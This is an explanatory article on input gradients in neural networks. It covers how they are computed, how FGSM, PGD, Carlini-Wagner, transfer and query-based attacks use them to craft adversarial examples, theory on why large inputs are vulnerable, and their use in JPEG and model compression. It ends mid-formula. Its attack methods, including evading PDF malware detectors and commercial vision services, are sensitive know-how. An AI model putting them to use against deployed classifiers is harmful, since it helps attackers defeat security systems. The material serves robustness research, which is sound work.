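# Uses of input gradients in adversarial robustness and neural network compression

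## What an input gradient is and how it is computed

An input gradient is a list of numbers, one for each value in the input of a neural network. Each number gives the rate at which the network's loss, or one of its outputs, changes when that input value changes slightly and everything else stays the same. For a photograph the input values are pixel intensities, so the gradient has the same shape as the photograph. If x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and L(x, y; θ) the loss, the input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives

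∇ₓL = (∂L/∂x₁, …, ∂L/∂xₙ), with θ held fixed.

The loss is a single number that measures how bad a prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and moves each weight a small step against its gradient, many thousands of times. The input gradient is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, so it describes how the loss changes when the input changes. Attackers use it to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. Researchers penalise it during training to make models harder to fool, and engineers use it to decide which parts of an image, a prompt or a network they can store coarsely.

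### A small example

A logistic classifier is a single artificial neuron that outputs the probability of one of two classes. Let its weights be w = (2, −1, 0.5, 0), with no constant term, and let the input be x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9) with correct label 1. The classifier first forms a weighted sum, the logit:

z = 2(0.5) − 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) + 0(0.9) = 1.0.

The logistic function turns this into a probability for the correct class, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) ≈ 0.731, so the classifier is correct with moderate confidence. The loss is −ln p ≈ 0.313.

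The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 ≈ −0.269. Each input value reaches the logit through its own weight, which gives

∇ₓL = (p − 1)w ≈ (−0.538, 0.269, −0.134, 0).

The absolute values of the input gradient's entries add up to about 0.941, which is its L1 norm. The gradient with respect to the weights has the same form, with the input in place of the weights: (p − 1)x ≈ (−0.134, −0.054, −0.108, −0.242).

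The fourth position shows how much the two gradients can differ. Its weight gradient is the largest of the four, so a training step would change that weight the most, but its input gradient is zero. An attacker therefore gains nothing by altering the fourth input value, and someone compressing the input can discard it without affecting this classifier.

### One forward pass and one backward pass

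The method of finite differences estimates an input gradient by changing each input value slightly, one at a time, and measuring the change in the loss. Raising the first value of the example from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.31326 to 0.30792, which gives an estimated slope of −0.534, compared with the exact −0.538. The method needs one evaluation of the network for every input value and one more for the starting point, or 3,073 evaluations for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The estimate is also sensitive to the size of the change. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large change distorts the slope, but shrinking it too far loses the slope in the computer's rounding.

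Backpropagation avoids both problems. It is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program one elementary operation at a time. In the forward pass, the program runs as usual and records its intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back towards the inputs, multiplying by the derivative of each operation along the way.

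On the example, the forward pass computes the four products wᵢxᵢ, then their sum (the logit), the probability and the loss. The backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, which is −0.269. Because the logit is a sum, the derivative with respect to each product is also −0.269. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so multiplying −0.269 by xᵢ gives the derivative for the weight, and multiplying it by wᵢ gives the derivative for the input. Baydin and colleagues point out that both gradients come from the same backward pass. Training software normally skips the multiplication by wᵢ because training does not use the input gradient, but a programmer can get it by requesting it.

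Deeper networks repeat the pattern. Suppose a network computes a = W₁x, sets the negative entries of a to zero (the common ReLU activation), and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to get one logit per class. Write p for the vector of predicted probabilities and y for the vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Then

∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ [ m ⊙ W₂ᵀ(p − y) ],

where m has a 1 for each hidden unit with positive aᵢ and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Read from right to left, the formula is the backward pass: the error at the output, back through the second matrix, through the units that were active, and back through the first matrix.

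The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of inputs. Baydin and colleagues put it at a constant multiple of that needed to evaluate the function, always below 6 and typically 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as the usual figure. By either estimate, the gradient for 3,072 pixel values takes about as much computation as a few evaluations, whereas finite differences would need thousands. An attack that takes a hundred gradient steps, or a training run that computes an input gradient for every example, would be infeasible with finite differences. The program does need extra memory, because it must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

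### Loss gradients, output gradients and the Jacobian

"Input gradient" can refer to the derivative of several quantities, and authors do not always specify which. In the example, the gradient of the logit is w = (2, −1, 0.5, 0), the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w ≈ (0.393, −0.197, 0.098, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (p − 1)w. All three point along the same line because the classifier has only one logit.

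A network with m outputs has m output gradients. Stacked as rows, they form the Jacobian J, a matrix with m rows and n columns that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. For cross-entropy loss the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y).

The loss gradient is thus a sum of the logit gradients, each weighted by the error in its class's probability. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that reverse mode computes such a sum in one forward and one backward pass, without building J. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, or 1,000 passes for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

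Attacks and gradient penalties mostly use the loss gradient. Researchers who explain individual predictions more often use logit gradients, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) instead differentiates the negative log-probability, to connect explanations with the theory of how training shapes a network's curvature.

The choice between the logit gradient and the loss gradient can change the conclusion. Multiplying all the weights in the example by 10 raises the logit to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. The logit gradient grows tenfold, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient drops from 0.941 to about 0.0016 because the classifier's error is now close to zero. Someone who looked only at the loss gradient would conclude that the new classifier is about 600 times less sensitive, although it assigns every input to the same class as before.

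### The first-order approximation and the dual norm

For a small change δ in the input, the gradient predicts the change in loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ.

This first-order approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, so it is less accurate for the larger of two changes to the example. When the first value is lowered by 0.1, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0538, close to the true rise of 0.0578. When it is lowered by 0.5, the predicted rise is 0.269, well below the true rise of 0.380.

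Suppose an attacker may choose any δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. To first order, the largest increase in loss the attacker can cause is the maximum of g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the input gradient. This maximum depends on how we measure the size of δ.

Under an L∞ budget of ε, which limits the size of the largest single change, every input value can move by up to ε independently of the others. Each term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The largest possible sum is therefore ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this optimal change, ε times the sign of each gradient entry.

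Under the L2 norm (Euclidean length), the best δ points in the direction of g, and the increase is ε times the L2 norm of g. Under the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), the best δ puts the full change of ε on the one input value whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude.

| Norm that limits the change | Best use of the budget | Norm of the gradient that counts | Worst first-order rise in the example |
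|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | move every value by ε along the gradient's sign | L1 | 0.941 ε |
| L2 | move along the gradient itself | L2 | 0.616 ε |
| L1 | change only the most sensitive value | L∞ | 0.538 ε |

The norm in the third column is called the dual of the norm in the first. In general, a change with Lp norm at most ε raises the loss, to first order, by at most ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives this in one line from Hölder's inequality, which bounds g · δ by the product of the two norms and holds with equality for the best choice of δ. The rows of the table are not on a common scale, because moving all n values by ε produces a change with L2 norm ε√n and L1 norm εn. Comparisons between norms therefore have to adjust ε.

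The same duality gives the distance to a decision boundary. For a linear classifier, Zhao shows that the smallest change that flips the decision has size |z| divided by the dual norm of the weights. In the example, this is 1.0/3.5 ≈ 0.286 under the L∞ norm. Multiplying the weights by 10 made the loss gradient collapse, but it leaves this distance unchanged at 10/35, because the distance divides the logit by the norm of its gradient and both grow tenfold. Researchers still use the average size of the loss gradient to gauge sensitivity. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses its L2 norm, averaged over the data, as one of several indicators. This seems reasonable for networks of similar confidence, but risky otherwise.

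Deliberate errors increase the loss more than random ones of the same size, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. If each input value in the example moves up or down by ε at random, the first-order change in loss has mean zero and standard deviation 0.616ε. An attacker can choose the signs so that every term increases the loss, for a total of 0.941ε. The gap is small here because the example has only four inputs. With n equally sensitive inputs, the worst-case change is √n times the standard deviation of the random change, or about 55 times for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

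Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended this argument to deep networks. A neuron with d inputs is normally given random starting weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output from becoming too large or too small. An L∞ attack adds up d terms of that size, so the total grows like √d. They proved that the same growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it persists after training, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, enlarged the images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the L1 norm of the gradient kept growing with √d, as did the share of images whose predicted class an attack could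 change. Strong adversarial training flattened the trend.

The first-order rule is only an approximation, because neural networks are nonlinear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained several convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with different defences and strengths, then attacked them with an iterative method that takes many gradient steps and so can follow curvature. Vulnerability plotted against average gradient norm fell almost on a single curve, whichever defence the network had received. This is good evidence that gradient size explains most of the vulnerability at the budget they used, 0.5% of the pixel range. It is weaker evidence for larger budgets, and they acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size. In a ReLU network, the logits are exactly linear in the input as long as the same hidden units stay active. A larger change switches units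 on and off, and the gradient at the starting point cannot be used to predict the slopes after that.

The input gradient is useful for attack, defence and compression because all three depend on how much a small input error affects the network. An attacker can add only a limited amount of error and uses the gradient to put it where it does the most harm. A defender trains the network to have a small gradient, so that no error within that limit does much harm. Lossy compression saves bits by introducing error, so an engineer compressing an input puts the error where the gradient is close to zero. The same reasoning applies inside a network, because rounding one layer's weights disturbs the values that the next layer receives, which is an input error for the remaining layers.

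### What an attacker can see

Computing g by backpropagation requires the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data. This is less than the knowledge assumed in a white-box attack, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure). A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attackers can estimate gradients by finite differences if the system returns probabilities, or compute them on a substitute model and hope that the resulting attack also works on the original system.

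White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test a system and its defences against the worst case. NIST also notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary continuously. Words are discrete, so a gradient for text is usually taken with respect to the vectors of numbers that a language model uses to represent words.

### How JPEG discards information

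JPEG, the most widely used format for photographs, is a codec, a program that encodes data into fewer bits and decodes them. The telecommunications standards body CCITT (1992) specified the procedure. The encoder cuts each colour component into blocks of 8 by 8 samples, then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which converts each block's 64 samples into 64 coefficients. One coefficient represents the block's average level, and the other 63 give the strength of progressively finer patterns of light and dark.

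Information is lost in the next stage, when the encoder divides each coefficient by its own step size, taken from a quantisation table of 64, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies the result by the same step size. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 4 and is restored as 40, an error of 3. With a step size of 50, it becomes 1 and is restored as 50. With a step size of 80, it becomes 0 and is restored as 0. The error is never more than half the step size, and larger step sizes produce smaller numbers and many more zeros.

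Finally, the encoder reads the rounded coefficients in a zig-zag from coarse patterns to fine ones, which tends to group the zeros into long runs. It then applies entropy coding, a lossless method that gives short codes to common values. For each block's average level, it stores only the difference from the previous block. The decoder undoes each stage in reverse order and recovers everything except the information lost in rounding.

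The JPEG standard prescribes no default quantisation table, so an application may choose values to suit its own images and viewers. If the viewer is a neural network, input gradients offer one way to choose them. The DCT is a linear change of coordinates that preserves lengths, so the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the DCT of the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the first-order rule still applies. In *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this kind rely on a first-order approximation that becomes inaccurate when the quantisation steps are large, which is when compression saves the most bits. They also note that differentiating through JPEG itself is difficult because rounding is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

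### Quantising, pruning and distilling a network

The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists quantisation, pruning and distillation as the most common ways to make a network smaller. Quantisation stores the network's weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. JPEG rounds its coefficients in the same way. Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher", usually by matching the teacher's probabilities for all classes.

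Engineers often combine the methods, for example by distilling first and quantising afterwards. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the order matters, because each step changes which functions the network can represent and therefore which settings are best for the next step. Engineers can quantise a network after training, which takes no further training resources, or during training, which lets the weights adapt to the rounding so that the network loses less accuracy.

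## Crafting adversarial examples with input gradients, from 2013

In 2013 two groups, one working on malware detection and the other on image recognition, showed that a search guided by gradients could find small changes to an input that fool a classifier. Later attacks refined the search, and theorists tried to explain why it succeeds so easily.

### The first gradient attacks

Spammers and malware writers were already altering their messages and files by hand to get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2013) automated the process. The attack lowers the classifier's "malicious" score while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. It repeatedly steps down the gradient of the score, moving the input back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside, until the score stops falling.

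They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that count how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurs. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. They set the detectors to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Five to ten additions were then almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts. A cap on the total number of additions is an L1 budget, so the dual-norm rule is to put the whole change into the most sensitive input. The attack accordingly raised the count of the keyword with the most useful weight to its upper limit, then moved on to the next.

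Neural networks resisted the attack better in this test because their score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards regions with many harmless files, and the attack evaded the networks much more often. The near-zero gradient had hidden adversarial examples without removing them, an early case of what researchers later named gradient masking.

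Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for images. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x, by minimising

c|r| + L(x + r, l),

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts against the loss. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, uses gradients together with an estimate of curvature. On AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs from the large ImageNet collection, the average change was 0.0065 of the pixel range, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

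Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable but left 51% of them correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that are too rare for random sampling to find, but scattered so densely that almost every image is near one.

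### The linearity explanation and FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, or εmn if the weights have average magnitude m. When n is large, the sum can therefore change a lot even if the change to each input is too small to notice.

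If a linear unit has 3,072 inputs, random weights of typical size 1/√3072 and pixel values of typical size 0.5, its output is typically about 0.5 in size. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the output by about 0.44, nearly as much as its typical size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

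If the loss is roughly linear near x, the dual-norm rule gives the best attack under an L∞ budget directly, and the adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one gradient computation. To push the input towards a particular wrong class, the attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of that class's loss.

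In the running example, the input gradient is (−0.538, 0.269, −0.134, 0), with signs (−1, +1, −1, 0). For ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the input from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9). The logit falls from 1.0 to

2(0.4) − 1(0.3) + 0.5(0.3) = 0.65,

and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.731 to 0.657. The loss rises by about 0.107, against a first-order prediction of 0.094. For ε = 0.3 the input becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9), the logit is −0.05 and the predicted label flips. This agrees with the distance of 0.286 to the decision boundary.

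The predicted loss is slightly off because the logistic loss is curved, but the attack direction is still optimal. The logit is linear in the input and the loss always rises as the logit falls, so no other change within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case with a logistic classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, then applied the same formula to other models, for which it is only an approximation.

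| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% without attack) | not reported |
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The budgets in the table are large. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that the digits are essentially two-tone and people still read them easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to pixels rescaled to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) argues that FGSM images with visible changes should not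 count as adversarial. But the method does not depend on visible changes. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the classification of an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity explanation by computing exactly where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. Images and their FGSM counterparts lay on different pieces, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is a single linear function around each image. But a function made of many pieces can still be nearly linear if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. Carlini and Wagner found something similar in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural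 Networks* (2016). Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the logit of the target class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The linearity explanation therefore seems roughly right for small changes but becomes less reliable as the perturbation budget grows.

### Projected gradient descent

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore raised the error rate by at most six percentage points, which suggests that a single long step wastes much of the budget.

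Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step α along the sign of its gradient entry.
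4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep pixels within their valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps. The attacker may also restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

PGD has no advantage over FGSM on the running example, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. But suppose the classifier also has one hidden ReLU unit that adds 10 · max(0, 0.15 − x₁) to the logit. The unit is inactive at the original input, so the prediction and the gradient there are unchanged. FGSM with ε = 0.4 moves the input to (0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.9), where the unit raises the logit by 0.5 to 0.1, so the attack fails.

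PGD with steps of 0.1 and the same budget, starting for simplicity from the original input, lowers the logit from 1.0 to 0.65, 0.30 and then −0.05, which already flips the label. The fourth step reaches the same point as FGSM, where the logit is back up to 0.1. But the gradient there shows that lowering x₁ now raises the logit, so the fifth step raises x₁ to 0.2. The same step would take x₂ to 0.7 and x₃ to −0.1, but the projection returns them to 0.6 and 0. The logit is now −0.2, lower than at any earlier step.

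Real networks behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD examples, with a budget of 8 grey levels out of 255:

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
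| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would overstate its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. The error can be much larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets, the networks resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

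A search that follows gradients uphill can get stuck on a minor peak. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but the loss at these peaks was very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They also found that as the allowed change grew, PGD's changes became less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it, which is consistent with the loss being close to linear only near the original image.

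### A loss that does not saturate

PGD can maximize any differentiable function, and cross-entropy is not always the best choice. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is almost zero, as it was when the running example's weights were multiplied by 10. FGSM still works there because it uses only the gradient's signs. If the weights are multiplied by 100 instead, the logit is 100, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM has no signs to use, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

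Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by working with the logits. For a target class t and logits Zᵢ, their loss is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. The attacker minimises f, which reaches zero when the target class catches up. With a positive κ, the search continues until the target leads by κ, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence. In the running example, the only logit is the lead of the correct class, and the gradient of that logit grows in proportion to the weights and never vanishes.

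Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss after comparing seven candidates in an attack that minimises the size of the change plus c times the loss. On 1,000 MNIST cases with randomly chosen target classes, the logit loss and cross-entropy always succeeded, but the logit loss needed an average L2 change of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Some candidates based on probabilities failed in more than half of the cases. Carlini and Wagner attributed the difference to how the gradient varies during the search. For one weaker candidate, the gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

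Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against this defense on every image. Gradient attacks also work on text, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) covers early examples.

### Transfer attacks

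An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its input gradient, but can compute the input gradient of a similar model. Biggio and colleagues tried this in 2013. They trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target detector, and the files they crafted with the substitute's gradient evaded the target almost as often as files crafted with full knowledge of the target.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one network can also fool another that shares none of its training data. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. Images changed just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%, whereas random noise of that size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

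Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the transfer of adversarial examples between models to attack commercial services that return only a label. The attacker collects a few dozen or a hundred inputs, such as ten images of each digit, asks the service to label them, and trains a substitute network on the answers. To create new queries, the attacker moves each existing input a small distance along the sign of the substitute's gradient for its assigned label, a direction in which the output changes quickly. After a few rounds of labelling and retraining, the substitute approximates the service's decision boundaries. The attacker then crafts adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the service.

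A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of examples crafted with simple logistic regression substitutes. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports that these attacks needed only 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues attribute the transfer to a correlation they found between the gradients of the substitute and the target. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that an attacker can also use a differentiable substitute to attack models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees.

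These high rates come from fairly simple tasks. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* found relatively little transfer between convolutional networks on ImageNet when the changes were as small as possible. This is consistent with the MNIST result, where small changes transferred poorly until the researchers enlarged them. Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. In the table above, PGD examples from a copy trained on ordinary images barely reduced the robust network's accuracy, while examples from a copy trained the same way as the robust network reduced it to 64.2%. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

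### Attacks without gradients

If a service returns probabilities, an attacker can fool it without using gradients. The earliest methods estimated the gradient by finite differences, which takes many queries on large images. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) replaced the estimate with a random search.

The search relies on the observation that successful L∞ attacks usually change every pixel by the full +ε or −ε. The running example has only 16 such combinations of signs, so an attacker could try them all. A small colour image has 2³⁰⁷², so Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels together. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to. In each round, it picks a randomly placed square, sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square, and queries the model. It keeps the new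 image only if the correct class's lead over the strongest other class has shrunk. The squares get smaller over time, much as a gradient method shortens its steps.

On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier black-box L∞ attack. It also had a higher success rate than white-box gradient attacks on some standard benchmarks. This qualifies Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which concerned only attacks that use gradients, and it means that PGD alone can overstate a model's robustness. Square Attack is part of the standard test suite AutoAttack because it uses no gradients and so is unaffected by gradient masking. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that Square Attack's performance varies between architectures and datasets, and that random search may be inefficient when the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

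Other attacks need only the final label, so a company cannot prevent them by withholding its model's weights, gradients and probabilities. Withholding these does make attacks harder, since each query takes time or costs money and a long series of queries may attract attention.

### Why larger inputs are easier to attack

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula εmn implies that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, provided that the average weight m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that it does not, because neurons with more inputs start with smaller weights, which leaves only square-root growth. Their theorem for deep networks rests on the following assumptions about a ReLU network:

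- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output.

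The standard random initialisation satisfies the assumptions about weights by design, and the first assumption is a good approximation at initialisation. Convolutional networks satisfy the last assumption except near the image's edges.

The main step of the proof is counting the paths from an input value to a logit. The derivative of the logit with respect to that input value is a sum over these paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is inactive. A fully connected network with d inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on has n₁n₂… such paths. Each has an expected squared contribution of about 1/(d n₁n₂…), because the factor of 2 in each weight's variance cancels the one-half chance that a ReLU is active. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared derivative is the number of paths times this contribution, or about 1/d.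 Each entry of the gradient therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, whatever the network's depth and widths. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of d such entries, so it grows as √d.

The result is the same for other norms if the change per pixel stays fixed. The Lp size of the attack then grows as d^(1/p), and the Lq norm of the gradient as d^(1/q − 1/2). Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, their product always grows as √d.

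This explanation attributes the vulnerability to the classifier. Other theorists had assumed that data spread out evenly over many dimensions, and had proved from this that robustness becomes harder in high dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images are not spread out this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. They argue that a larger image should, if anything, be easier to classify.

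The assumptions about weights stop holding once training begins, so the claim about trained networks rests on experiments. The extra pixels in the enlarged CIFAR-10 images were copies that added no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, grouped them into 12 classes and shrank them to lower resolutions. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and this gap widened as √d. They suggest that, away from the training data, networks tend to return to their initial behaviour, which would explain why a theorem about random weights predicts the behaviour of trained networks so well.

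This evidence has limits. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the assumption about variances, although the authors expect the principle to extend to them. The experiments on image size used attacks with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one grey level. Changes this small cannot be stored in an ordinary 8-bit image, and they test the first-order theory where it should work best.

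### A 2026 theorem on convolutional networks

A large gradient does not by itself prove that an adversarial example exists, because the slope might change before the input reaches the decision boundary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) provides such a proof for two-class convolutional networks with random weights. It shows that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded Euclidean length changes the predicted class with probability at least 95%.

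The bound on the step's length does not grow with the number of input values d. If most of these values are well away from zero, the input's length is of order √d, so the step is shorter than the input by a factor of about √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the step is about 0.26% (1/√d) of the input's length, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. No attack can do much better in general, because even a single random linear neuron requires a change of this order.

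The proof shows that the first-order approximation holds far enough to reach the boundary. With high probability, three things are true of such a network:

- Its output at the original input has size at most a.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout this region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. This argument assumes continuous movement along the gradient, and the full proof extends it to a single step. The third condition is the hardest to prove, and Daniely and Mehalel derive it from a new bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input.

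Earlier theorems had proved that fully connected networks have adversarial examples at the same distance. For convolutional networks, a 2025 result had shown only that adversarial examples exist at a greater distance, without giving a way to find them. The new proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths vary, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. Like Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, the result applies to networks before training. It shows that convolutional networks start out vulnerable, but leaves open whether a suitable training method could remove the vulnerability.

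## Penalising input gradients during training, 1991 to 2019

Gradient penalties are older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network to do better on characters that it had not seen in training. Their method, double backpropagation, adds a term to the training loss that grows when a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. In its usual form, the penalised loss is

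L(x, y; θ) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖₂²,

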